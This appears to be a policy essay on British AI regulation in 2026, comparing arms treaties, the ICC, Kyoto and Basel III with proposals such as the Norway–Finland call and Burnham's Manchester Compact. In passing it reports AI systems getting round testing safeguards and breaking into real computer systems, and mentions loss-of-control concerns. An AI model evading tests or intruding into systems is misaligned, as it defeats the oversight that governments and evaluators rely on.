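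Britain nevertheless kept the tax and in June 2026 banned under-16s from social media, which drew a warning from the US Embassy about the burden on American firms. Ministers can therefore regulate American technology companies and withstand the consequences. The suspended deal also suggests that not regulating AI earns less goodwill than they might hope, since Washington froze it when Britain had no AI law. An AI law could still be worse received than a tax, because Washington could respond by taking away AISI's early access to models.

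### Britain's decision to wait

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but it has not published a bill. The government regulates AI where people use it, through existing regulators and laws on data protection, equality and consumer rights. Narayan defended this approach in the Commons in May 2026, as Westminster Brief recorded. When his Labour colleague Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's testing had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, he replied that some of them were already illegal, that the government would enforce the law robustly, and that it was still discussing further policy. Earlier in the session, he said that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allowed ministers to bring unregulated chatbots under its rules on illegal content.

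Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked in September for a comprehensive AI law with stronger independent oversight. The government's reply in November emphasised existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He gave no timetable, though he accepted that governments might need to introduce safeguards before the Manchester summit. Disagreement within the government may be part of the reason. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

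One argument for waiting is that Britain's market is small enough that a developer could leave it or delay new models there, and British companies would then lack tools that their competitors have. Another is that rules Britain wrote alone might have to change as soon as other countries agreed on something different. If Britain waits, Burnham can also tell other leaders that he wants a common standard rather than a British one, which should make his proposals easier to accept.

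But Britain could wait a long time for an international agreement. If the G20 reached one in November 2027 and a bill then took a year to pass, Britain would have a law around the end of 2028, months before a general election due by August 2029. Trump has rejected international guardrails, so an agreement may come late or never. If the government legislates only after an agreement, countries that refuse to sign can stop Britain from having a law.

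*Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a blog post by oliritchie, makes the fullest case for legislating first. It proposes a frontier AI regulator that would enforce the testing and transparency promises companies made in Seoul. The post argues that regulating developers is more efficient, because when a model needs better protection against users who try to get round its safeguards, a regulator can ask its developer once instead of asking thousands of businesses that use the model and cannot fix it. It also argues that developers may become less willing to share models with AISI as those models become more dangerous.

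It argues that a country with its own rules has something to trade in international negotiations, as well as evidence about what works. The EU's experience partly supports this. American companies helped shape the Code of Practice because a law was coming, and they answered the AI Office's questions because they had to. But Britain would have less influence than the EU, and an ineffective law would give it little to trade.

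A common objection is that developers would share less with AISI if a regulator could use the information against them. oliritchie takes this seriously and suggests keeping AISI and the regulator separate, with strict limits on what passes between them. AISI already withholds confidential information from existing regulators. Avoiding regulation also did not secure AISI's access to Mythos 5.1.

Another objection is that a British ban would not protect Britain from a virus designed abroad with the banned model, and would deprive it of a tool for finding a cure. The post answers that making a virus is much easier than stopping one, so access to the model might not help much. If that is true, Britain would lose less by banning the model, but a British law would reduce the danger only if it changed what developers did abroad. In the table, Britain alone could not make them do anything expensive.

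This suggests that ministers do not have to choose the same order for every rule. A duty to report serious incidents and hand over risk assessments would be light enough to impose now, even if Britain acted alone. It could be lighter still if Britain copied the EU's wording, since developers already prepare these documents for Brussels and could send AISI the same ones. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails, and two of them, openness about risks and independent checks, would fit such a law. Amodei proposed similar principles for AI legislation in a November essay, IBTimes UK reported, so at least one large developer could hardly call them unworkable.

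Copying the EU would have political drawbacks. Ministers would be adopting rules they had no vote on, and Washington might object to the principle even if the rules cost companies little. But only a much larger market could make developers accept a requirement to wait for test results before releasing a model anywhere. Burnham's order makes sense for that kind of rule if he is willing to make an agreement without the United States.

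## How other international norms fared without the United States

Since 1997, governments have banned two kinds of weapon, founded an international criminal court and limited greenhouse gas emissions without US participation, with very different results. The G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, which Burnham has taken as his model, is a different kind of precedent because the United States helped to lead it.

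### Two weapons bans

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government to return by the end of 1997 and sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. Arms talks usually worked by consensus, so any government could block them. Axworthy's plan let willing governments go ahead while a coalition of charities, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, put pressure on the rest. American negotiators asked for a long delay and for exceptions, including one for the mines in South Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

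Norway used the same method against cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode and lie in the ground like mines. Norway began in early 2007, a few months after Israel's war in Lebanon left huge numbers of unexploded bomblets in fields and villages. Governments adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The United States objected that the weapons were useful and that a ban would complicate fighting alongside its allies.

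Britain had used cluster munitions heavily. According to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), British and American forces used nearly 13,000 of them in Iraq in 2003, containing about two million bomblets. British officials hoped to keep two types when they went to the treaty negotiations in Dublin, but Gordon Brown, then prime minister, gave up both during the conference. The negotiators also let treaty members take part in joint operations with countries that use the weapons, so Britain and other NATO members could join the treaty and still operate alongside US forces.

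The bans on landmines and cluster munitions changed what their members do. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 members of the mine treaty. Of these, 94 have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, and 32 have cleared all known minefields on their territory. The cluster munitions convention has 112 full members, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) found no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. But Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) lists 18 countries that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, including the United States, Russia and China, and none of them has joined.

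The United States followed much of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions for years without joining either treaty. It has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and it last used cluster munitions in 2009, in Yemen. In 2016 Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, decided to stop, citing weak orders and the political climate. Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) describes how in March 2026 the American admiral in charge of the Middle East condemned Iran for using cluster munitions, which he called "inherently indiscriminate", although the United States still stocks them. Stigma probably explains only part of American restraint, because for most of those years American forces were fighting insurgents, against whom such weapons are of little use.

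### The withdrawals

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested both bans much harder. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. According to the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, no state had ever left a global humanitarian treaty before. Later that year Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty, citing the "security situation in our region" (Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). Ukraine announced that it was suspending the mine treaty until the war ends, although the treaty does not allow suspension, and has since made and used new mines.

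Some of the countries that left the mine ban treaty plan to acquire landmines on a large scale. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland wants almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers and that Finland plans to make a million from 2028. The combined total is more than a quarter of the number that the treaty's members have destroyed since the 1990s.

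Disapproval from other countries did not stop the treaty withdrawals. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that at least 47 countries condemned Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions convention. Five countries later withdrew from the mine treaty, even though at least 22 members expressed deep concern and 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against the withdrawals, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). The mine treaty is still attracting members, including Lebanon, which joined during a conflict.

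Russia, which has laid mines across Ukraine and never joined either treaty, did far more than the United States to cause the withdrawals. But the United States added to the damage. Between July 2023 and October 2024 it announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, some of which passed through Germany, a member of the convention that bans them. In late 2024 it also gave Ukraine anti-personnel mines, which Ukraine had promised never to acquire. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, rolled back limits on American use of mines in December 2025, and that the Pentagon has reportedly agreed to buy at least $210 million of cluster munitions from an Israeli state-owned company.

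American restraint was therefore easy to reverse. Hegseth only had to change a policy, whereas Poland had to give six months' public notice, during which other governments could object. Britain should expect the same difference in AI between developers or governments that merely follow a norm and those that have formally agreed to it, although formal agreement delayed Poland's withdrawal only briefly.

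### A court that Washington attacks

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. A group of like-minded countries chaired by Canada pushed for it, and Britain joined that group before the final negotiations in Rome in 1998, where 120 states voted for the court and seven, including the United States and China, voted against. Washington objected mainly that the court could try citizens of non-member countries, including American soldiers, without their government's consent for crimes committed on a member's territory.

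American policy toward the International Criminal Court has changed with the presidency. In the early 2000s the United States persuaded about a hundred governments to promise not to hand over Americans to the court, and it cut military aid to some that refused. It later became friendlier, and in 2011 it voted for the Security Council to refer Libya to the court. In 2020 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the prosecutor, which President Biden lifted. The second Trump administration reimposed sanctions in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By the end of that year it had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors.

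Those sanctions work largely through private companies, because an American bank or software firm that serves a sanctioned person risks prosecution at home. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Months later the court was preparing to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

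The International Criminal Court has kept working. Seventy-nine members, including Britain, publicly defended it after the US sanctions order of February 2025, and the next month the Philippines handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte. Members are much less reliable when a case involves a powerful non-member state. Mongolia welcomed Vladimir Putin in 2024 despite a warrant for his arrest. In 2025 Hungary welcomed Benjamin Netanyahu, who also faced a warrant, and announced that it was leaving the court. The court thus reaches people whose countries' current governments are willing to hand them over.

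### Kyoto and the missing emissions

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. President Clinton's government signed it, but the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, and the EU then led the effort to save it.

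The absence of the United States gave the other large emitters more bargaining power over the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol could take effect only if the industrialised countries that ratified it had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1%, which left 63.9%. Without Russia's 17.4%, the total would have been 46.5%, too low for the treaty to take effect. Russia was slow to ratify, but in May 2004 Putin promised to speed up the process on the same day that the EU agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in February 2005.

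Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period complied, nine of them by buying emission credits from abroad. Some had easy targets because their industries had collapsed along with the Soviet Union. Canada, which was far above its limit, withdrew in 2011 and so avoided having to buy credits. The protocol did little to limit world emissions of carbon dioxide, which rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly because of growth in countries such as China that had no target.

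The EU built a market in emission permits to help meet its Kyoto Protocol target, and kept it after the protocol's first period ended. The market made thousands of power stations and factories pay for pollution. A rule made for an international agreement can therefore survive as domestic law even if the agreement falls short.

### The G20 after 2008, with the United States inside

Burnham told the UN in September 2026 that the small working groups the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis had worked as a way to agree principles for each country to put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). Burnham hopes to use Brown's G20 presidency as a model for AI, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico article.

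Brown hosted the G20's London summit in April 2009, but President Bush had convened the first leaders' meeting in Washington the previous November. Middle powers did much of the preparation for London, since pairs of richer and poorer countries, such as Canada and India, chaired the working groups. The main dispute was between the United States, which wanted other countries to spend more, and European governments, which wanted financial regulation first. The outcome included something for both: a tripling of the International Monetary Fund's resources to $750 billion, new rules on bankers' pay and a published list of tax havens (Telegraf's *G20 decide injectarea a 5.000 miliarde de dolari în economia mondială*). President Obama said he had come partly to provide American leadership (EUobserver's *G20 radically strengthens IMF in 'new era'*).

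The most important financial standard that followed was Basel III, which a committee of central banks and regulators agreed in 2010. It required banks to normally hold core capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, equal to 7% of their assets, weighted by risk, up from 2%. The committee has no legal power, so governments wrote the standard into their own laws, which were the only means of enforcing it. Members then inspected one another's rules and published grades. In 2014 they found the EU's version materially non-compliant, but the finding carried no penalty.

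Britain had influence over financial norms for a reason that does not apply to AI. London and New York are the world's two main financial centres, so foreign banks need approval from British and American regulators to operate there. The two countries used this position in January 1987, when they announced a joint standard for bank capital. Japan and other countries agreed to a version of it within about a year because their banks did not want to lose access. Britain was a critical state for a norm about banks, but it would be one for frontier AI only if the main developers needed the British market as much as foreign banks did.

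Basel III shows how American hesitation can delay other countries' adoption of an international standard. Governments agreed the last part of Basel III in 2017. American regulators proposed rules to implement it in 2023, but American banks strongly opposed the rules. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the British version by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about when the United States would implement it. British regulators supported the standard but did not want British banks to bear its costs while their American competitors did not.

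The G20 can still issue declarations without the United States. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* points to the one that leaders adopted in Johannesburg in November 2025, which called for AI to be "human-centered" and "development-oriented". It did not require any regulator to change its rules, so it is a poor substitute for what the G20 summit Gordon Brown hosted in 2009 produced.

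### Military AI

The closest precedent is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. South Korea hosted the second in September 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. Middle powers started the process, as they did with the mine ban, but the organisers wanted every military power to take part.

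International summits on military AI won wide support at first. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the "Call to Action" in The Hague. More than 60 endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul, but China did not. A Reuters report on the 2026 summit, published in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, says China endorsed neither text, which conflicts with 2023 coverage of the first. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the third text, "Pathways to Action", in Spain. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, by Horowitz and Kahn, notes that both also sent substantially smaller delegations than they had sent to Seoul.

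Support from other countries fell as well. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit endorsed the text at first. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 later that month, and the list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites delegates who said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign.

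The wording is too mild to explain the fall. The text contains 20 principles, such as keeping humans responsible for AI-powered weapons, testing systems robustly and having a clear chain of command. Governments need to share information about their oversight only where national security allows. REAIM (2026) begins with the benefits of military AI, including better protection for civilians and soldiers. If the United States will not endorse a text this mild, softening a British draft may not win its support.

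Britain is on the list of endorsers, a year after it joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris statement, so it is at least sometimes willing to endorse an AI text that the United States has refused. Of the five countries that left the mine treaty, only Finland endorsed. The other four, Poland and the Baltic states, may have been unwilling to annoy Washington while they feared Russia, but Japan and South Korea also depend on American protection and both endorsed.

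The two weapons treaties grew after the United States refused to join them, whereas REAIM shrank. Petrova credits the treaties' spread to a partnership between campaigners and leading states. REAIM may have shrunk because it lacked such a partnership, since the main campaign against autonomous weapons has put its effort into a UN treaty instead. REAIM's members also have little to show their voters, because governing software better produces nothing as visible as a destroyed weapons stockpile.

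Horowitz and Kahn want the middle powers to carry on anyway, using the summits to train smaller militaries and share good practice, regardless of how much the great powers take part. RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit, and thinks that if there is one, it will have to do more than produce another document.

### What made the difference

The table compares the six cases and grades how strong each norm is now.

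| Norm | Who led | US position | What outsiders did | Strength in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine ban, 1997 | Canada | Refused, wanted exceptions | US largely stopped using mines, then lifted its limits. Russia laid them on a large scale | Followed by most members and checked by campaigners. Five have left |
| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | Norway | Refused, citing military need | US stopped using them but supplied Ukraine | Followed by members and checked by campaigners. One has left |
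| Criminal court, 1998 | Canada and like-minded states | Refused, fearing trials of Americans | US helped at times, then imposed sanctions | Enforced against some, ignored for the powerful |
| Kyoto, 1997 | EU | Signed, then rejected it | China's emissions grew fast | First-period targets followed and checked. Now superseded |
| Bank capital, 2010 | US, Britain and other financial centres | Took part | Many copied the standard | Followed and checked. Last part delayed |
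| Military AI, 2023 | Netherlands and South Korea | Endorsed two texts, not the third | Too early to tell | Stated |

The Kyoto Protocol and the mine ban differ most in how much their members could achieve by themselves. Croatia, which declared in March 2026 that it had finished clearing its mines, benefits regardless of who else joins the ban, but a European country that cuts its emissions is still harmed by other countries' emissions. Frontier AI resembles Kyoto on the dangers that most worry AISI's staff, because countries that follow a safety norm would still be exposed to those that don't.

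The effect of a safety norm depends on which developers follow it. As an invented example, suppose there are five frontier developers, four of them American. Each independently has a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster, and following the norm would reduce that to 0.5%. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵) if nobody follows the norm, 8.2% if only the non-American developer does, 3.9% if only the four American developers do, and 2.5% if all five do.

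Kyoto is a misleading guide to AI in two ways. Emissions came from millions of sources under many governments, so persuading a few companies could not have solved the problem, whereas in the example four companies could remove most of the risk. But a single reckless AI developer could be more dangerous than all the careful ones together, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. Anthropic feared that such developers would set the pace if the careful ones paused.

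Stigma worked against weapons such as cluster munitions because people could see the victims and because the rule was simple, since a commander either fires a cluster shell or does not. An AI safety norm usually asks whether a company tested a model well enough, and few people will feel revulsion at a weak evaluation. British disapproval is unlikely to move President Trump, who dismisses fears about AI safety. It may work better on companies, which need customers and depend on researchers who could work elsewhere. Google did at least defend its record over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

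Stigma also restrained countries least when the banned weapon became most valuable to them. Mines had a modest military use for most countries in 1997, and Finland and Poland lost little in peacetime by forgoing them. They changed their minds when they feared an invasion. Governments already regard frontier AI as economically and militarily valuable, so an AI norm would face from the start the kind of pressure that the mine ban faced only after about 25 years. This is a reason to begin with practices that require little sacrifice from governments even in a crisis, such as reporting accidents.

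The weapons bans also benefited because outsiders could see whether countries complied. Campaigners have no inspection powers, but they have published a report on the mine treaty every year since the late 1990s, using casualty records, official statements and photographs. According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), researchers found images suggesting that American forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not cover such mines, but the campaign was still able to raise the question of their use. Governments could check compliance with the Kyoto Protocol from records of the fuel each country burned.

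Outside groups can check what AI companies publish, as METR and the Future of Life Institute already do, and can test any open-weight model. They have no comparable evidence about models that companies use only internally. A British-led norm would therefore be easier to check without American help if it required something visible, such as publishing a test report by a fixed date, rather than promises about internal development.

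Private companies helped some of these norms and harmed others. Textron stopped making cluster munitions although no law required it to. European power companies put a price on carbon because EU law required it, and banks hold more capital partly because lenders and investors check how much they have. In each case the company's home government had imposed the rule or at least left the company free to follow it. When Washington sanctioned the International Criminal Court's staff, American companies had to act against the court. Safety frameworks spread among American AI developers while the federal government was mostly indifferent to them, but the June 2026 order on foreign users showed that the government's position can change within hours.

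An international AI body would also need its own computers and software. The International Criminal Court found out late how much of its daily work depended on suppliers subject to US government orders. A testing network that Britain coordinates could avoid some of this dependence by keeping its methods and results on systems that its members control.

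## An agreement the US could join, or one without it

In autumn 2026, governments began two attempts to agree on how to control frontier AI. Norway and Finland wrote a demanding text and published it with the leaders who were willing to sign, none of whom were American or Chinese. Britain announced that it wanted a Manchester Compact and gave itself a year to bring in the US and China.

### The Norway–Finland call

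Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN on 21 September 2026. They pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. In the official text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make three demands:

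- Companies should develop open safety procedures, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region get scientific expertise and evaluators they can trust.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

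The signatories address their call for mandatory testing to companies, but only governments can make a test mandatory, and no signatory commits to passing a law. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and specifies no thresholds. Governments had also failed to produce thresholds after the Seoul summit.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is not entirely encouraging, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose what to show it. An AI agency on the same pattern would inspect countries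 like Norway, but could inspect US companies such as OpenAI only where the United States allowed it.

Reports differ on how many countries signed. The official list at the launch has 22 leaders, including two from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the Dutch government's version has 21 countries. Other leaders can still sign.

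Only five of the 20 signatories are G20 members in their own right (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye). India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, all of which LaForge and Orr wanted in their bloc, did not sign at the launch. Neither did France or Britain, where Mistral and Google DeepMind are based. No signatory is home to a developer of the most capable models. The Netherlands has the best claim to be a critical state because ASML is based there, but the signatories did not mention chips.

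### Why Britain stayed out

Britain's absence looks odd, because AISI already does the kind of testing that the signatories want. The clearest explanation came from a critic, the former cabinet minister Darren Jones, who traces Britain's caution partly to AISI's access to American models. In Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, he called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and saw no reason not to join them. He wanted Britain to sign and then offer to broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply the call. He thought the two governments could find a "landing zone" for mandatory testing without any company or country losing its competitive advantage.

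Burnham's remarks that week support Jones's reading. Shortly before his first meeting with Trump, he said he wanted a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI without more guardrails, and that he "would want to assure President Trump" that Britain would take this approach. He would have found that harder to say if he had signed a demand for a new international institution.

However, signing the call seems to have done other countries little harm, as the US was evidently willing to go on working with them. On 15 November Australia, Singapore and the UAE, which had signed the call, joined Britain and others in signing the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led agreement on protecting AI supply chains. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission, also signatories of the call,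 would probably follow within a week.

Staying out did not protect AISI's access either. Three days after the launch, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had examined them. Burnham's defenders can reply that Britain regained its access within weeks by lobbying, and that ministers might have been received less warmly if he had signed. Britain also had more to lose than Australia or Singapore, because AISI's early access to American models was unusually good.

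Britain has since moved closer to the countries behind the call without signing it. In October it formed a security partnership with Canada. On 12 November Narayan and his Norwegian counterpart agreed to explore closer work on testing between AISI and AI Norway. They also said they would look for ways British and Norwegian initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Agreements like these are unlikely to annoy Washington, but they do not create a rule that several countries share.

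### The Manchester Compact

Burnham spoke at the UN on 22 September, the day after the Norwegians and Finns launched their call. Koopman reported that Burnham wanted a single set of principles and standards and argued that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. He named the Manchester Compact on 30 November in front of the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. He wants G20 leaders to sign it when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

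He proposed four guardrails. News reports describe the last of them differently, so the list follows the government's own text, from 10 Downing Street:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
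- People can trust that AI will do good, particularly in medicine and science, and that anyone who would misuse it cannot get it.

Some reports describe the last guardrail only as sharing the benefits of AI, which is uncontroversial. The government's version also covers misuse, which is harder to agree on. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot stop criminals from getting them, so a strict rule on misuse would burden open-weight developers most, and many of them are Chinese.

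Burnham's guardrails on incident reports and independent checks closely resemble the Norway–Finland demands, but he does not require testing before release, propose thresholds or call for a new institution. Britain therefore starts the negotiation with a weaker text than the one it declined to sign, before Washington has asked for changes.

The government gave its reasons for urgency in a letter from AISI, published on the day of the hearing, and Burnham read the letter's warning about human control to the MPs. He had asked AISI to set out its strongest concerns in time for the committee, according to a source quoted by Politico and relayed by Enikos. AISI is a directorate of a government department, so it had little choice about writing the letter. The warning may still be right, and AISI did say that it was highly uncertain, but a foreign government looking for an excuse could dismiss the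 letter as British lobbying. Burnham also gave evidence of immediate harm. He told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, IBTimes UK reported, and that a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to be one of them.

British critics mostly complain that the plan is vague. Enikos reports that Burnham's team was still working on the principles the weekend before the hearing. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs Parliament's cross-party group on AI, said the principles needed a great deal of work. An unnamed Labour MP called the British approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

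That confusion may come from a question officials have not settled. A senior figure familiar with the government's discussions told Politico that Britain had to build something close to a "coalition of the willing". Another said that success would be a huge victory for the middle powers. Such a coalition can go ahead without the United States, but a G20 agreement is much harder to reach that way because G20 leaders normally act by consensus, despite the exception in Johannesburg.

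### A year to negotiate

The negotiation will begin slowly. As of early December 2026, Burnham was due to take over the G20 presidency from Trump at the Miami summit later that month. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that Burnham would outline his ideas there, and AISI had promised to publish details of new international standards beforehand. British officials planned to promote the four guardrails in private meetings. They expected no separate session on AI and thought the war in Ukraine would dominate because Trump had invited Russia.

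Jonathan Black, formerly Britain's G20 "sherpa", the official who negotiates on a leader's behalf, expects only general remarks in Miami. In his experience, the sherpas' first meetings, in December or January and then in March, settle roughly what the leaders will try to agree. If he is right, Britain has about three months to decide what it wants.

This timetable conflicts with Burnham's own warning to the MPs that November 2027 would be "too late" to agree safeguards. AISI's figures on cyberattacks may explain his view. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double three times between the hearing and the Manchester summit. Leaders would then sign rules for models that could handle tasks eight times as long as those that worried AISI when it wrote its letter.

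Trump had dismissed the idea before Burnham named the Compact, writing in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). China had endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts but was not among the early signatories of the Norway–Finland call. Chinese negotiators would probably object most to independent checks, if these meant letting foreigners examine model weights and training.

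Canada is more sympathetic. Enikos names Carney and President Macron of France among the people who persuaded Burnham that AI mattered. But Carney has already signed the Norway–Finland call, which is more demanding than the text Britain is offering.

### Breadth against depth

An agreement that attracts many countries usually asks less of each. Political scientists call the number of members its breadth and the size of the change it requires its depth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explained why depth is easy to overestimate in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*

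Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states keep most of their treaties, even when nobody punishes them for breaking one, because they mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Other scholars had concluded from this high compliance that penalties matter little. A deeper agreement requires states to change more of what they would otherwise do. This gives each member more to gain by cheating, so the agreement needs heavier penalties. On this view, perfect compliance with the New Delhi declaration would not be an achievement, because almost nobody has to do anything to comply.

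Britain has to weigh how much frontier development an agreement covers against how much it cuts the risk. As an invented example, suppose every model under development carries a similar risk. A narrow agreement that covers 10% of frontier development and cuts the risk there by 80% would reduce the total risk by about 8%. A broad agreement that includes the United States and China, covers 90% and cuts the risk there by 10% would reduce it by about 9%.

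| Agreement | Share of frontier development covered | Cut in risk within that share | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and deep | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Broad and shallow | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Broad, with a deeper group inside it | 10% deeply, 80% lightly | 80% and 10% | 16% |

The broad agreement comes out slightly ahead, but it would fall behind if its members cut their risk by less than 8.9%, or if the negotiation had more than about a one-in-nine chance of failing and producing nothing. The example also leaves out the delay. Governments could sign the narrow text now, while the broad one would be ready in November 2027 at the earliest.

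The 10% cut is probably an overestimate too. The leading American developers already publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test at least some of their models. If the Compact required only that, it might cut risk by 1% across 90% of development, or 0.9% in total. A text that the US would happily sign is likely to require little more than these existing practices.

The figures for the narrow agreement are just as optimistic, because the countries that signed the Norway–Finland call do not have 10% of frontier development on their territory. If they have 1%, cutting the risk from that development by 80% would reduce total risk by only 0.8%. They could cover much more development by setting conditions on what foreign companies may sell to them. If that extended the same rules to half of frontier development, total risk would fall by 40%. But a developer would accept such a costly rule only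 to sell in a very large market, and the signatories do not include Japan, India or South Korea.

The last row of the table shows the most attractive result, in which a small group makes demanding promises, everybody else makes modest ones, and the combined gain is nearly the sum of the two. This works only if the existence of the demanding text does not lead the United States to refuse the modest one. The draft State Department letter reported in August, which warned Pax Silica members about "duplicative initiatives", suggests that the United States might refuse.

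In a later paper, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that the order in which states join can soften the trade-off. If the keenest states found an agreement and admit others only when they are ready for its terms, it can end up deeper than one that included everybody from the start. Norway and Finland are following roughly this order, while Burnham wants the reluctant members present when the text is written. The Nordic approach is difficult because the states keenest on an agreement have almost no frontier AI, so a demanding agreement among them would do little until a critical state joined.

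### Companies sign for themselves

In November, France tried a different way to bypass the American government. Macron held an online meeting of leaders and AI companies on 9 November, and the Élysée published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Seven companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Burnham took part and offered AISI's help.

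The companies agreed to disclose known risks and to provide ways to interrupt their models. Their evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control. The signatories will also work towards early warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that people can compare models. Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, said after the meeting that states could still monitor models in different ways.

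The Paris Call covers far more frontier development than the Norway–Finland call because American companies signed it directly, but it has no timetable or penalties. In the Global News article *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. The Seoul commitments partly support his view, though they also show that a published promise with a date can get several companies to act. The Paris signatories' promise would be easier to check if they announced when the first risk assessments would appear.

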